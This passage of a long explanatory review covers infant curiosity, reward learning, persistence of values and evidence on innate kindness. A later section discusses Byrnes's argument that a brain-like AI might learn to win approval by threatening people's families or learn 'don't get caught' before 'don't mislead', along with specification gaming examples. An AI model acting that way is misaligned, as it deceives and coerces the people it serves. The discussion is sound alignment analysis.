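In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) tested whether infants prefer the most surprising events. They showed 42 seven- and eight-month-old infants a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, and the probability that a toy was inside differed from box to box. They used a statistical model to estimate the probability p of each new event from what the infant had already seen. An event's surprisal, −log₂ p, is 0 bits if the event is certain and 1 bit if its probability is one half.

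The infants were more likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event carried about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049), but it was larger in a second experiment with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen. An infant rewarded only for prediction error should have kept watching the most surprising events.

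A preference for moderate surprise steers an infant away from complicated noise, such as static, but not from simple noise, such as coin tosses. Every toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, close to the infants' preferred level, however long the infant watches. To avoid both kinds of noise, the infant would have to track how much it was learning.

Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, looked for signs of such tracking in eight-month-olds. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen, vanished and reappeared in one of four places. In each sequence, one place was the most likely, with a probability of 60%, 80% or 100%. For each appearance, the researchers calculated the information gain, which measures how much the event should change an ideal observer's expectations:

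information gain = Σ p(new) log₂ [p(new) / p(old)]

The sum runs over the four places. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each place starts with a probability of 25%. After the shape appears in the top left corner, the probability for that corner rises to 40% and the others fall to 20% each, a gain of 0.078 bits. If the shape appears there again, the probability for that corner rises to 50% and the others fall to about 17% each, a gain of only 0.029 bits.

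Surprise and information gain can differ considerably. Suppose the shape has appeared in the same corner ten times and then appears elsewhere. By the same counting method, the surprisal is 3.8 bits, almost twice that of the first appearance. The information gain is only 0.034 bits, less than half that of the first appearance, because one exception barely changes a well-supported expectation.

Of the three measures, information gain best predicted the infants' looking. They looked longer when there was more to learn and tended to look away when there was little. In a larger sample that included some of the same infants, de Boer and colleagues again found that information gain predicted looking time and surprise didn't. Infants also looked longer at less predictable sequences, so learning progress wasn't the only influence.

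None of the sequences was pure noise, since even the least predictable had one place that was more likely than the others. The experiment therefore didn't test whether infants eventually give up on something they can't learn. Like Kidd and colleagues' experiments, it measured only looking, which is weak evidence of reward.

If infants who seek information learn more, differences between them might grow over the years. De Boer and colleagues gave 60 of these children an intelligence test at three and a half. In a model that allowed a curved relationship, sensitivity to information gain accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ. But the researchers' planned straight-line analysis showed no significant relationship (p = 0.27), and the link was significant only among the 20 most sensitive infants. These results are too weak to show that early curiosity makes children more capable.

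### A simulated infant, a robot and artificial fish

In simulations, researchers can add or remove a reward and see what changes. Spisak and colleagues built a simulated infant with four limbs, one of them connected to a mobile. The program divides each limb's possible activity into ten levels and gives each level an interest score. When the error in predicting the mobile's response exceeds a threshold, the score for that level jumps to 1; otherwise, it falls by 0.1. The program then adjusts the infant's movements towards the level with the highest score.

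The simulated infant learned to move the connected limb more than the others, but it took over a minute. Six-month-olds did so almost from the start. The simulated infant was also more active overall when its movements controlled the mobile than when the mobile replayed movements from another run. When the researchers stopped the network from learning to predict the mobile, the simulated infant could no longer single out the connected limb. When they removed the push towards interesting movements, its activity fell as well.

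A form of the noise problem appeared in the model. The movements of the unconnected limbs had no reliable relationship with the mobile, so their effects stayed unpredictable and their interest scores stayed fairly high at every level. These scores dropped only after the researchers disconnected the mobile, when nothing happened whatever the simulated infant did. The model still found the right limb, so a curiosity reward can work well enough in a simple setting even when it is vulnerable to noise.

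The match with infants is weak evidence that infants learn this way. The researchers chose the network's learning rate to fit the infants' results. They also describe a simpler program by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues that makes no predictions and just repeats movements that produce an effect. It too comes to prefer the connected limb. Prediction could explain why some infants briefly kick harder when the mobile stops responding, and Spisak and colleagues' model showed the same burst in some runs. But studies don't consistently find this burst in infants.

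Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, measured how much curiosity helps in a harder task. Their simulated robot had wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors, and it learned to follow commands such as "push left green pole". Its actions earned the sum of three rewards:

total reward = curiosity + reward for carrying out the command + variety of movement

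The curiosity term measures how far each observation changes the robot's internal estimate of what is going on, using the same kind of formula as information gain. The robots trained on 60 of the 180 commands their vocabulary allowed. With full curiosity, they carried out 85.1% of the other 120 correctly, compared with 41% without it. Partway through training, the curious robots often acted as if they were playing, without carrying out the command.

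Robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after twice as much training, so curiosity greatly reduced the practice needed but wasn't essential for learning to combine words. It also didn't make up for a narrow range of experience. Robots with the same curiosity but only 48 possible commands succeeded on 29% of the commands they hadn't trained on. A voice also helped by naming whatever goal a robot had reached, even when it wasn't the goal in the command, so the robot could learn the words for something interesting it had come across by chance.

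Justin Wood's laboratory removed all outcome rewards. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), artificial fish grew up in virtual tanks proportioned like those in an experiment on real fish. A curiosity algorithm provided their only reward, which they earned by failing to predict the consequences of their actions. Nobody had programmed them to like other fish, but they came to prefer members of the group they had grown up with, as real fish do.

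It is surprising that curiosity would produce a preference for familiar companions, since it should favour strangers. One possible explanation is that other fish are the least predictable things in the tank, so a young fish earns the most reward by approaching them while it is learning, and it comes to place a high value on approaching fish that look like them. If so, the simulated fish became social because they were drawn to unpredictability, the same weakness that makes an agent watch static, and a flickering light might have attracted them just as well. The simulation shows that a social preference can develop without an innate reward for company, but not that real fish lack such a reward.

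### Skills without a purpose

Curiosity tends to produce broad competence because it rewards learning before anyone knows which skills will be useful. But each kind of curiosity fails in its own way, and what the agent learns still depends on its surroundings.

None of the four rewards determines what the agent does with its skills. Tinker and colleagues' robots explored because of curiosity, but they pushed an object to the left on command because they received an external reward for obeying. With a different external reward, they could have used the same skills to do the opposite of every command. Empowerment, by definition, measures how reliably actions change outcomes, not whether the outcomes are good. Yiu and colleagues mention that infants learn to use sticks to reach distant objects. An infant could use the same control over a stick to pull a toy closer or to hit a sibling.

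## Why do some learned behaviours last after the reward stops?

In the simplest model, learned behaviours fade once the reward stops. Suppose an infant gives a face a value of 0.875 because milk has followed it, and then the milk stops. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value halves each time the face appears without milk, and after ten times it is below 0.001. By the same rule, people whose parents praised them for saying thank you should drop the habit soon after leaving home, but most don't. Rigoli cites a large body of evidence that people acquire their ethical values before adulthood and mostly keep them.

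A behaviour can stop while the learning behind it survives. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue because the cue no longer brings food will often respond again in a different cage or after some time has passed. This helps explain why old habits come back, but not why some never go away. Those lasting habits have several possible explanations, which could all be true at once.

### Cues that become rewards

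A rat that has repeatedly seen a light just before food arrives will later press a lever that only turns on the light. The light seems to have become a conditioned reinforcer, though the rat may still be pressing because it expects food rather than because it values the light itself.

Experimenters separate these possibilities by making the food bad after the rat has learned about the light, a procedure called devaluation. A rat that values the light only as a route to food should then have no reason to turn it on, while a rat that values the light itself should keep working for it, since only the food has become bad. Withholding the food would be a poor test, because the rat might press for a while and then give up in either case.

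Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, paired a cue with sugar water, then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue.

A practised action can persist as a habit after its reward is devalued, as *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* shows. Its rats had long pressed a lever for saccharin, and illness then cut their saccharin drinking from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. They still preferred the saccharin lever when it delivered nothing, mainly in the first minute of the test, but they may just have been repeating an old movement. Parkinson's rats had not learned to press their lever for food, so the value probably belonged to the cue.

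*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports the same result in eleven rats. The rats worked more for a cue that had come before food than for a control cue (p = 0.043), and devaluing the food made no detectable difference. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, so the experiment is better evidence that the cue kept some of its value than that it kept all of it.

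Cues can also attract a rat by signalling a particular outcome. In another experiment, Burke and colleagues took a cue that already predicted one flavour of pellet, added a new cue, and switched to a second flavour that the rats liked equally well. The food was as good as the rats expected, so the new cue should have produced no reward prediction error and gained no general value. But it could still signal which flavour was coming, and the rats worked for the cue. The experiment used only five rats, but the result suggests that the same cue could be valuable both in itself and as a sign of something else.

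An animal's response to a cue seems to depend less on the food's current value when the cue is further removed from the food. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which a light came before food, and later a tone came before the light, without any food. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Learned value can explain this. The tone gained its value from the light while the light still had value. If the animals stored only that value, with no link to the food, learning that the food was bad would not affect their response to the tone.

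The light in Rescorla's experiment lost its effect, but Parkinson's cue kept some of it. Rigoli concludes that animals value such a cue partly for itself and partly as a sign of food. The results may also be hard to compare directly, because Rescorla recorded automatic responses to the cues, while Parkinson's rats had to work for the cue. Nobody has tested whether animals will work for the tone after the food has lost its value.

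Conditioned reinforcement explains how a value can persist when the reward that created it changes, but not how it could last for decades with no reward at all. An animal that keeps getting the cue and nothing else eventually stops working for it. Money keeps its value because it still buys things. A childhood habit would also need some occasional reward, such as a word of thanks.

It is also unclear how the process could apply to anything as abstract as respect for tradition. Rigoli suggests that someone who has come to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents might infer a general value behind all three and pursue it in new situations, but no experiment has tested this.

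### An internal copy of a caregiver's approval

Parents can't praise a child when they are out of the room. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and then use that prediction as a reward when no caregiver is there.

In one experiment, a simulated agent moved around a small grid containing obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching the square. A route with four forward steps therefore gave a total reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. The same route then gave −0.18, while standing still gave 0, and the agent soon stopped going to the square.

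A second agent also had a network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. Its total reward was:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of that reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver leaves. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

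The agent's behaviour persists because its network trained only on rewards from the period when the caregiver was present. If the network had continued training afterwards, and had counted every unpraised visit to the square as a reward of zero, its prediction would have faded like any other learned value. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed the agent to ignore the lack of praise while the caregiver is away. This is sensible, since a parent who has gone out hasn't withdrawn their approval, but the agent didn't learn to do it.

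The internal reward also helped agents learn in harder grids. Some agents trained with one obstacle, then practised with five after the caregiver left. They did better than agents that stopped learning at that point, and not detectably worse than agents that the caregiver still rewarded. Recognising a green square is easier than planning a route to it, so the internal reward could still be accurate in grids where the old routes failed.

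In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent whenever a second player reached the square, which the player could do only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent continued to help in new grids after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder, which might seem more natural, the agent would have learned to value moving boulders.

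Errors in the internal reward caused a different problem. When the network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly scored as good, much like the boat that circled the same green blocks. More feedback would have helped, since each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's squared error about tenfold. But what a parent approves of is much harder to learn than a simple approval of green squares.

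Children do receive the kind of feedback the model requires. In *Happily Unhelpful*, parents ranked praise among the main motives for their children's helping, even at young ages. One mother said that her 23-month-old son's help was usually unhelpful, but that she praised him anyway while correcting him. The simulation shows that a separate predictor of praise could keep a behaviour going, but neither it nor the parents' reports show that a child's brain trains one.

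### Rewards that reduce later helping

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, found that toddlers helped less after receiving prizes for helping. If rewards from adults gave helping a lasting value, the toddlers should have helped more, or at least no less.

An adult at a desk kept dropping things, such as a pen, and failing to reach them. Many toddlers pick up the object without any reward. In one group, the adult offered the child a cube in exchange, which the child could drop into a machine to make it jingle. In the second group, she thanked and praised the child, and in the third, she took the object and carried on. The 36 children who helped five times went on to nine more trials with no cubes or praise, and with an attractive toy in the opposite corner.

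| Adult's earlier response (12 children each) | Later trials in which children helped |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Praise | 81% |
| Cube | 53% |

Two children stopped helping completely, and both had received cubes. They account for part of the difference, but the other ten in that group still helped only about 64% of the time on average.

The simple learning rule can't produce this result. Suppose helping is worth 1 to a toddler and the cube adds another 1. The learned value of helping should rise towards 2 while the cubes last, then fall back towards 1. It should never fall below 1, where it would have been without any cubes. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the children came to see helping as a means of getting something better, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. But the children might also have been disappointed, waiting for another offer, or even punishing an adult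 who had stopped giving them cubes.

Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello tested that last possibility in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (2016). In two experiments with 96 children in total, a child and a puppet pulled a rope together, and the child received three marbles while the puppet received one. Some children got a small gift for each marble they gave the puppet. Once the gifts stopped, these children shared less than those who had received praise or no reward.

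In the first experiment the puppet gave the gifts and later refused to give more, so the children had a reason to retaliate. In the second, an adult gave the gifts instead, and the effect on sharing marbles was weaker and not quite significant (p = 0.075), although it was clear when the researchers combined the two experiments. In a final task with stickers, the children who had received gifts gave away about as many as the others, but needed more prompting. Retaliation therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, though it may have added to it.

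Both studies came from the same institute and share an author. In an undergraduate thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated the toddler experiment with 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, and found no loss of helping. All 18 children who had received toy banknotes helped in every later trial, but so did nearly all the other children. The task may have been too easy to reveal a loss of motivation, because the toys were next to the children instead of across the room and helping took little effort. The children were also more than twice as old as the German toddlers.

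Rewards can increase helping while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. The paper attributes the difference between this result and those of the German studies to timing, because the children in the German studies received their rewards after helping. But the adults in those studies also offered the reward in advance. The results more likely differ because Guttmann and colleagues measured helping while the reward was still on offer, and the German studies measured it afterwards.

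The evidence makes it fairly likely that prizes can weaken an already strong motive, but not that they always do. Praise did no comparable harm, which fits the idea that children internalise approval. However, children who got no response helped just as much as those who were praised.

### Learning that slows, and experiences that people avoid

A value will also last if the brain becomes slower to change it. After ten unrewarded occasions, about 0.1% of a learned value remains if the learning rate is 0.5, and about 90% remains if the rate is 0.01. Imprinting in chicks, which depends on a sensitive period, is close to an example of this.

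The evidence is weaker for human values. Rigoli points out that people mostly keep the values they formed when young, but this could be because learning slows with age or because their surroundings stay much the same. An adult who lives among people with similar values still gets approval for holding them. Zebra finches give another reason for caution. Their adult song seemed fixed, but it often deteriorated when researchers suppressed dopamine at the song's boundaries.

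Early values could also last without a sensitive period, by influencing which values come later. An answer posted under the question *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* gives the example of someone who learned as a child that stealing is wrong and later meets a moral theory that permits robbing a bank if the money makes enough people happy. They may reject the theory, adopt it only for other questions, or choose a version that forbids theft. The answer also proposes that, because the brain prunes unused circuits, the circuits that last are those that lead people into situations where they will use them. This is a plausible account of why childhood matters so much, but the answer offers no experimental evidence for it.

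People can also preserve their values by avoiding experiences that would change them, such as trying addictive drugs. A commenter on Seth Herd's post *Human preferences as RL critic values* argued that examining a person's reward circuitry alone could not reveal their dislike of heroin, since the circuitry would score the drug very highly. Herd replied that people predict withdrawal and a ruined life and give those outcomes a very low value.

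Herd's explanation is probably enough to account for the heroin example, so that example doesn't show that people protect their values for their own sake. Byrnes gives a better example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Someone years into a nuclear disarmament project is offered a drug that would leave them blissfully at peace with the world as it is. They would refuse, however pleasant the drug, because taking it would make them stop working on disarmament.

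Avoidance can preserve a value even in an infant, who can't foresee that an experience would change what it wants. Rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a cue previously paired with electric shocks. A rat that never turns on the cue can't discover that the shocks have ended. Similarly, a child who runs from every dog gets few chances to learn that most dogs are harmless.

### Learning too much or too little

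These ways of preserving a value are useful only if the value is worth keeping. Byrnes describes the resulting dilemma for a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does. One learning process gives it knowledge of the world, and another adjusts its desires to match its reward function. If the second process keeps running, the AI's desires come to reflect the reward function's mistakes as well as its purpose. An AI rewarded for human approval, for example, might learn to get it by threatening people's families. If the second process stops early, the AI keeps the desires it has at that point, and those depend on what it happened to experience first.

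Byrnes argues that specification gaming happens when further updates make an agent's desires worse, and goal misgeneralisation happens when the updates that would have corrected them never come. The boat that circled for points and addiction in people are evidence of the danger of continued learning. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin and Harlow's monkey that turned its mothers' painted faces to the wall are examples of desires that were never corrected. The monkey's preference did no harm, but it shows how an accident of early experience can last.

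Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping agent had both problems. Its internal reward stopped learning too early, and its behaviour then kept adapting to the errors in that reward. Freezing the behaviour along with the reward would have prevented the loops, but agents frozen this way did worse in the grids with more obstacles.

Byrnes sees another problem with stopping early. Suppose a system has learned to value "human flourishing", which is a loose set of associations, and then encounters a new technology that fits some of them and conflicts with others. A person can use their innate evaluators by imagining the result and noticing how they feel about it. A system without human-like evaluators can't do this, and might decide almost at random.

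Stopping somewhere in between would work only if the system learned the intended goal before it learned the loopholes, and Byrnes doubts that it would. People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so a learner may learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", if it ever learns the second. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is a good reason not to rely on timing alone.

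Byrnes finds it more promising to let only some experiences change desires. Human compassion may already work this way. Byrnes hypothesizes that people learn how to feel about others mainly when someone is physically present, and keep using what they learned when alone. If so, getting away with a small betrayal of an absent friend wouldn't teach them that friends don't matter. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's network follows a similar rule, which preserved the agent's helping behaviour, but this isn't evidence that brains use the rule.

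A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer every day and rarely minded, and concluded that much of morality comes from culture rather than innate social instincts. This history suggests that being around another person is not enough to teach compassion. It doesn't refute Byrnes's rule, because the rule is about when people learn and not what they learn.

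## Are infants born with a reward for kindness?

An infant could have every reward described so far and still be indifferent to what happens to other people. Rewards for food, soft contact, novelty and control would make it skilful, and even sociable, because other people supply most of the food and contact. But it would care about its mother's headache only if the headache affected its own rewards, for example by delaying a feed.

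An infant cares about another person's headache for its own sake only if that person's good or bad fortune acts as a reward or punishment for the infant. Much of human morality seems to rest on this kind of concern, so its origin matters more for values than the origin of a taste for sugar. Psychologists have looked for signs of this concern in infants too young to have learned kindness from anyone.

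### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), six- and ten-month-old infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character then pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 26 of 28 reached for the helper. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that judging others by how they treat third parties is a biological adaptation.

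Reaching for one character shows a preference, not just attention. It doesn't show that helping is rewarding, because the infant got a toy by reaching, not another act of help.

The preference itself also had a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and Scarf and colleagues argued in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) that infants like whichever character they associate with bouncing. When the climber bounced after the hinderer's push, infants preferred the hinderer. But infants might take the bounce as a sign of joy, as Woo notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023), and liking whoever makes others happy would be close to concern for others. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), Hamlin removed the bounce and found that infants still preferred the helper, but only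 when the climber gazed towards its goal, which suggests that the preference depended on understanding what the climber wanted.

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) repeated a version of the experiment in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Two separate groups of experimenters ran the replication, and neither found a preference clearly above chance.

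The largest test is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants on the hill scene, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. The helper was chosen by 49.3% of infants who saw a climber with a goal, while 55.9% of those who saw the characters push a lifeless object chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

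With roughly 300 infants in the social condition, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The result is hard to reconcile with a true rate of 60%, let alone the 93% reported in 2007. Some infants probably reached for whichever character was easier to grab, which would pull the figure towards 50%, but the original experiment had that problem too. The preference may be small, or may develop later than psychologists thought. It is no longer good evidence that infants are born liking helpers.

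Infants may still notice helping. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants looked more at characters who helped, but did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests that an infant who sees one character help another may conclude that the helper cares about that particular individual, not that the helper is nice in general. If so, the infant has no special reason to reach for the helper.

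### Newborns watching a hill

By six months, infants have already received a great deal of help. To find out what infants are born with, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested newborns about five days old in a hospital in Catania for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. The newborns saw two looping animations side by side for a minute, then the same pair with the sides swapped. In each, a faceless grey ball tried twice to climb a slope. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other.

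| What the newborns saw | Looking at "helping" | Looking at "hindering" | Looked longer at "helping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball that tried to climb | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same pushes on a lifeless ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Repeat with a ball that tried to climb | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

The comparison with the lifeless ball is important because it shows that newborns weren't just attracted to upward pushes. Geraci and colleagues registered their plan for the repeat in advance, which rules out choosing the analysis afterwards. But the repeat had no lifeless ball, because Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns.

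The groups were also small. If 14 of 18 newborns look longer at helping, the true proportion could be from about 52% to 94%. In the original experiment, the whole difference came from the first minute, when the newborns looked at helping for 27.5 seconds and hindering for 12.8 seconds. In the second minute, they looked at both about equally. The repeat didn't show this change, so it is unclear how stable the effect is within a session.

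Even if larger studies confirm the result, it is evidence only of attention. It would still be a striking predisposition, because a fetus can learn voices and tastes but can't see anything like these animations, and five days is very little time to learn what helping looks like.

However, the newborns may have responded to coordinated movement rather than to help. The helper moves the climber the way it was already trying to go, while the hinderer moves it the other way. Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may prefer to watch individuals whose actions are aligned, without any sense that one action is better. In another of their experiments, newborns looked for 44.5 seconds at a ball approaching another ball and for 25.1 seconds at a ball backing away, though neither act has any moral content. An attraction to coordinated movement could work like the early bias towards faces, giving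 infants more chances to learn about cooperation without making cooperation rewarding.

Research on adult chimpanzees gives another reason to distinguish noticing helpful behaviour from caring about it. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) found that chimpanzees and humans were about equally sensitive to such behaviour, and concluded that humans differ in how they act on what they see.

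Crying comes closer to an evaluation than looking does, because distress is clearly negative. Geraci and colleagues cite experiments in which newborns became more distressed when they heard another newborn cry than when they heard a recording of their own crying or a matched control sound. This distress could still be a reflex, and the newborn does nothing to help the other baby.

### Toddlers who help unasked

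By the middle of their second year, children act to help others. In 2006, Warneken and Tomasello put 24 eighteen-month-olds in ten situations in which an adult seemed to need help. *Why help others?* describes one in which the adult had trouble opening a cabinet and toddlers opened the door. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once, though the adult offered no reward or praise. They helped less in comparison scenes where the adult had no such problem, such as when he had thrown an object down on purpose.

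*Why help others?* also describes an experiment in which children of two and a half could pull either a lever that rewarded only themselves or one that also rewarded another child. Most chose the lever that rewarded both, and when the roles were reversed, their choice didn't depend on what the other child had done earlier. The children gave up nothing by being kind, so the experiment doesn't show how much they valued kindness.

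Toddlers evidently find something about helping rewarding, because they help repeatedly without a prize, as the unrewarded children in the later experiment on prizes also did. But it is hard to isolate what the reward is. The child might value the adult's success, the adult's attention, or the satisfaction of seeing the cabinet door open. The last of these would result from imitative incentive learning, which Rigoli's review describes as taking on a goal that another person is pursuing. A toddler who had adopted the goal of opening the cabinet would look very helpful without necessarily caring how the adult felt.

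Toddlers' helping is the best evidence for a reward, but it is the weakest evidence that the reward is inborn, because an eighteen-month-old has had eighteen months of experience. The newborns' looking is the strongest evidence of something inborn and the weakest evidence of a reward.

### Where concern could come from

The case for an innate evaluation of helpful acts rests on how early the signs appear and on the cross-cultural evidence that Rigoli reviews. An innate circuit that recognises help may also be plausible. Geraci and colleagues point to evidence that visual areas of the brain distinguish chasing, helping and hindering by patterns of movement, so genes might be able to specify such a circuit without the infant first forming a concept of help. But this account lacks a demonstration that the recognition is connected to reward. If a strong connection were present in the first year,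 the ManyBabies infants should have chosen the helper.

Concern might instead grow out of simpler rewards. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no circuit of its own. In his account, an infant learns that its own pain is bad, then extends that value to other people's pain because the two are similar. Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. For example, some people like feta and dislike tofu. When somebody else falls over, the infant's own knee doesn't hurt, so the prediction of pain is wrong. It should fade, just as the child who had once seen a spider in the kitchen stopped being afraid of the kitchen.

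Contagious crying partly answers this objection. If another baby's cry is unpleasant in itself, the infant receives a real punishment each time it hears one, and the learned value doesn't have to fade. But this punishment gives the infant a reason to get away from the noise, which isn't the same as a reason to comfort the other baby.

A reward for attention from other people has a similar weakness. Dahl and colleagues quote the advice that, for children of two to five, "our attention is the ultimate positive consequence". Helping is a good way to get attention, but so is bullying, as they also point out. A reward for attention will therefore produce kindness only where kindness gets more attention than the alternatives.

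Caregivers and culture can arrange for kindness to be rewarded. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that since early in human history, approval and disapproval have passed norms from person to person by acting as reinforcement and punishment. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* challenges the view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for processing norms, and offers an explanation based on cultural evolution. This account best explains why people vary so much in whom they are kind to, which would be odd if an innate detector for suffering were enough to determine kindness.

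Caregivers' approval can teach a child only if the child already cares about it. Learning from approval also doesn't easily explain the toddlers who helped without praise, unless they had already internalised earlier approval. Differences between infants might help show how much caregivers contribute. *Variability in social reasoning* examines whether infants' security with their caregivers affects how they interpret helping scenes, and cites earlier work that supports both universal expectations and individual differences. A link between security and interpretation wouldn't establish how much caregivers contribute, because an infant's temperament could affect both.

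### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes's hypothesis combines an inborn reward with learned concepts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places a set of innate social drives in the steering subsystem. *Social drives 1* divides the output of one proposed circuit into four rewards. The reward a person gets depends on whether they see another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

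| How the child regards the other person | The other person isn't thinking about the child | The other person is thinking about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone the child admires | Sympathy reward: their happiness is good and their suffering is bad | Approval reward: their liking and admiration are good, and their blame is bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering is good | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them is good |

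Sympathy reward and approval reward depend on what a person believes as well as what she sees. A girl who learns that her friend is in hospital feels bad, though she can see nothing wrong. If she realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment, she feels good even though nothing around her has changed. Byrnes explains this by proposing that learned predictors feed into the reward, so a reaction to a friend's face can extend to the thought of the friend.

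If the reward depended only on sight, the girl could stop the punishment by turning her back on a crying friend. She would learn that suffering she can't see doesn't hurt her. Because the punishment instead continues for as long as she believes her friend is unhappy, she has a lasting reason to help.

She can still escape by changing what she thinks about, so Byrnes predicts that sympathy reward will sometimes make people less kind. They may avoid the sufferer, decide that the person is doing fine, or come to see them as unimportant, as an enemy or as hardly a person. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, he compares this to litter in a park. Most people would pick up a single piece, but they would sit somewhere else if someone had emptied a dumpster on the grass. Helping should therefore be most common when another person's distress is noticeable but bearable.

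Approval reward is supposed to counteract the urge to look away, because people enjoy the thought of others seeing them as compassionate. According to *Reward Function Design*, they can get a faint version of the reward by imagining an admirer's reaction, and Byrnes guesses that some do so thousands of times a day. Byrnes explains pride this way. Approval reward would also explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem, since sympathy reward alone should only return them to how they felt before.

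The two rewards should lead toddlers to react differently when they see an adult in difficulty. A toddler with only sympathy reward should be equally content if somebody else helps, while one with approval reward should want to be the helper, preferably with someone watching. In a 2012 experiment by Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, were smaller after an adult received help than when no help came, whether the child or another person had helped. That fits sympathy reward better than approval reward, but smaller pupils could reflect either relief or a loss of interest once the problem was solved.

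Little else in the infant research bears directly on the hypothesis. Infants in the hill experiments saw everything that happened, so the results can't show whether they were responding to what they believed or only to what they saw. A better test would give toddlers good reason to think someone in the next room was upset, and see whether they went to help or avoided the door. Children with callous traits, who react weakly to other people's distress, would make a useful comparison. Evidence from the brain is even scarcer. Byrnes calls the model speculative and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies.

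A commenter on *Social drives 2* objected that approval can explain why people punish a breach of a norm once everyone admires those who punish, but not how the practice began. Byrnes answered that ordinary conflicts could have started it. If Alice wants pizza and her sister's push for sushi is about to succeed, Alice gets angry for reasons unrelated to approval. Onlookers learn that anger at someone's behaviour is a sign of disliking it, and can then use anger to impress people who share the dislike. This explanation is coherent, but Byrnes concedes that he hasn't worked out how the brain would come to treat a friend as an enemy.

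The hypothesis is also hard to test in early infancy, when a test would be most informative. An infant can't be rewarded for believing that someone is happy until it can form that belief, so an inborn circuit could have little to respond to for months. Byrnes could therefore have accepted either the ManyBabies result or its opposite without changing his hypothesis.

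## What happens when a built-in signal is missing or altered?

Researchers can't ethically remove a reward from a child to see what it does, but some children are born without a signal that almost everyone else has. The evidence is clearest when doctors can supply the missing signal and see whether behaviour changes, as they can with leptin, a hormone that reduces hunger. They can't give the sense of pain to children born without it, though in some families geneticists know which gene is responsible. For interest in faces and people, researchers can usually only compare infants who have more of it with infants who have less, and something else may explain why they develop differently.

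### Hunger without leptin

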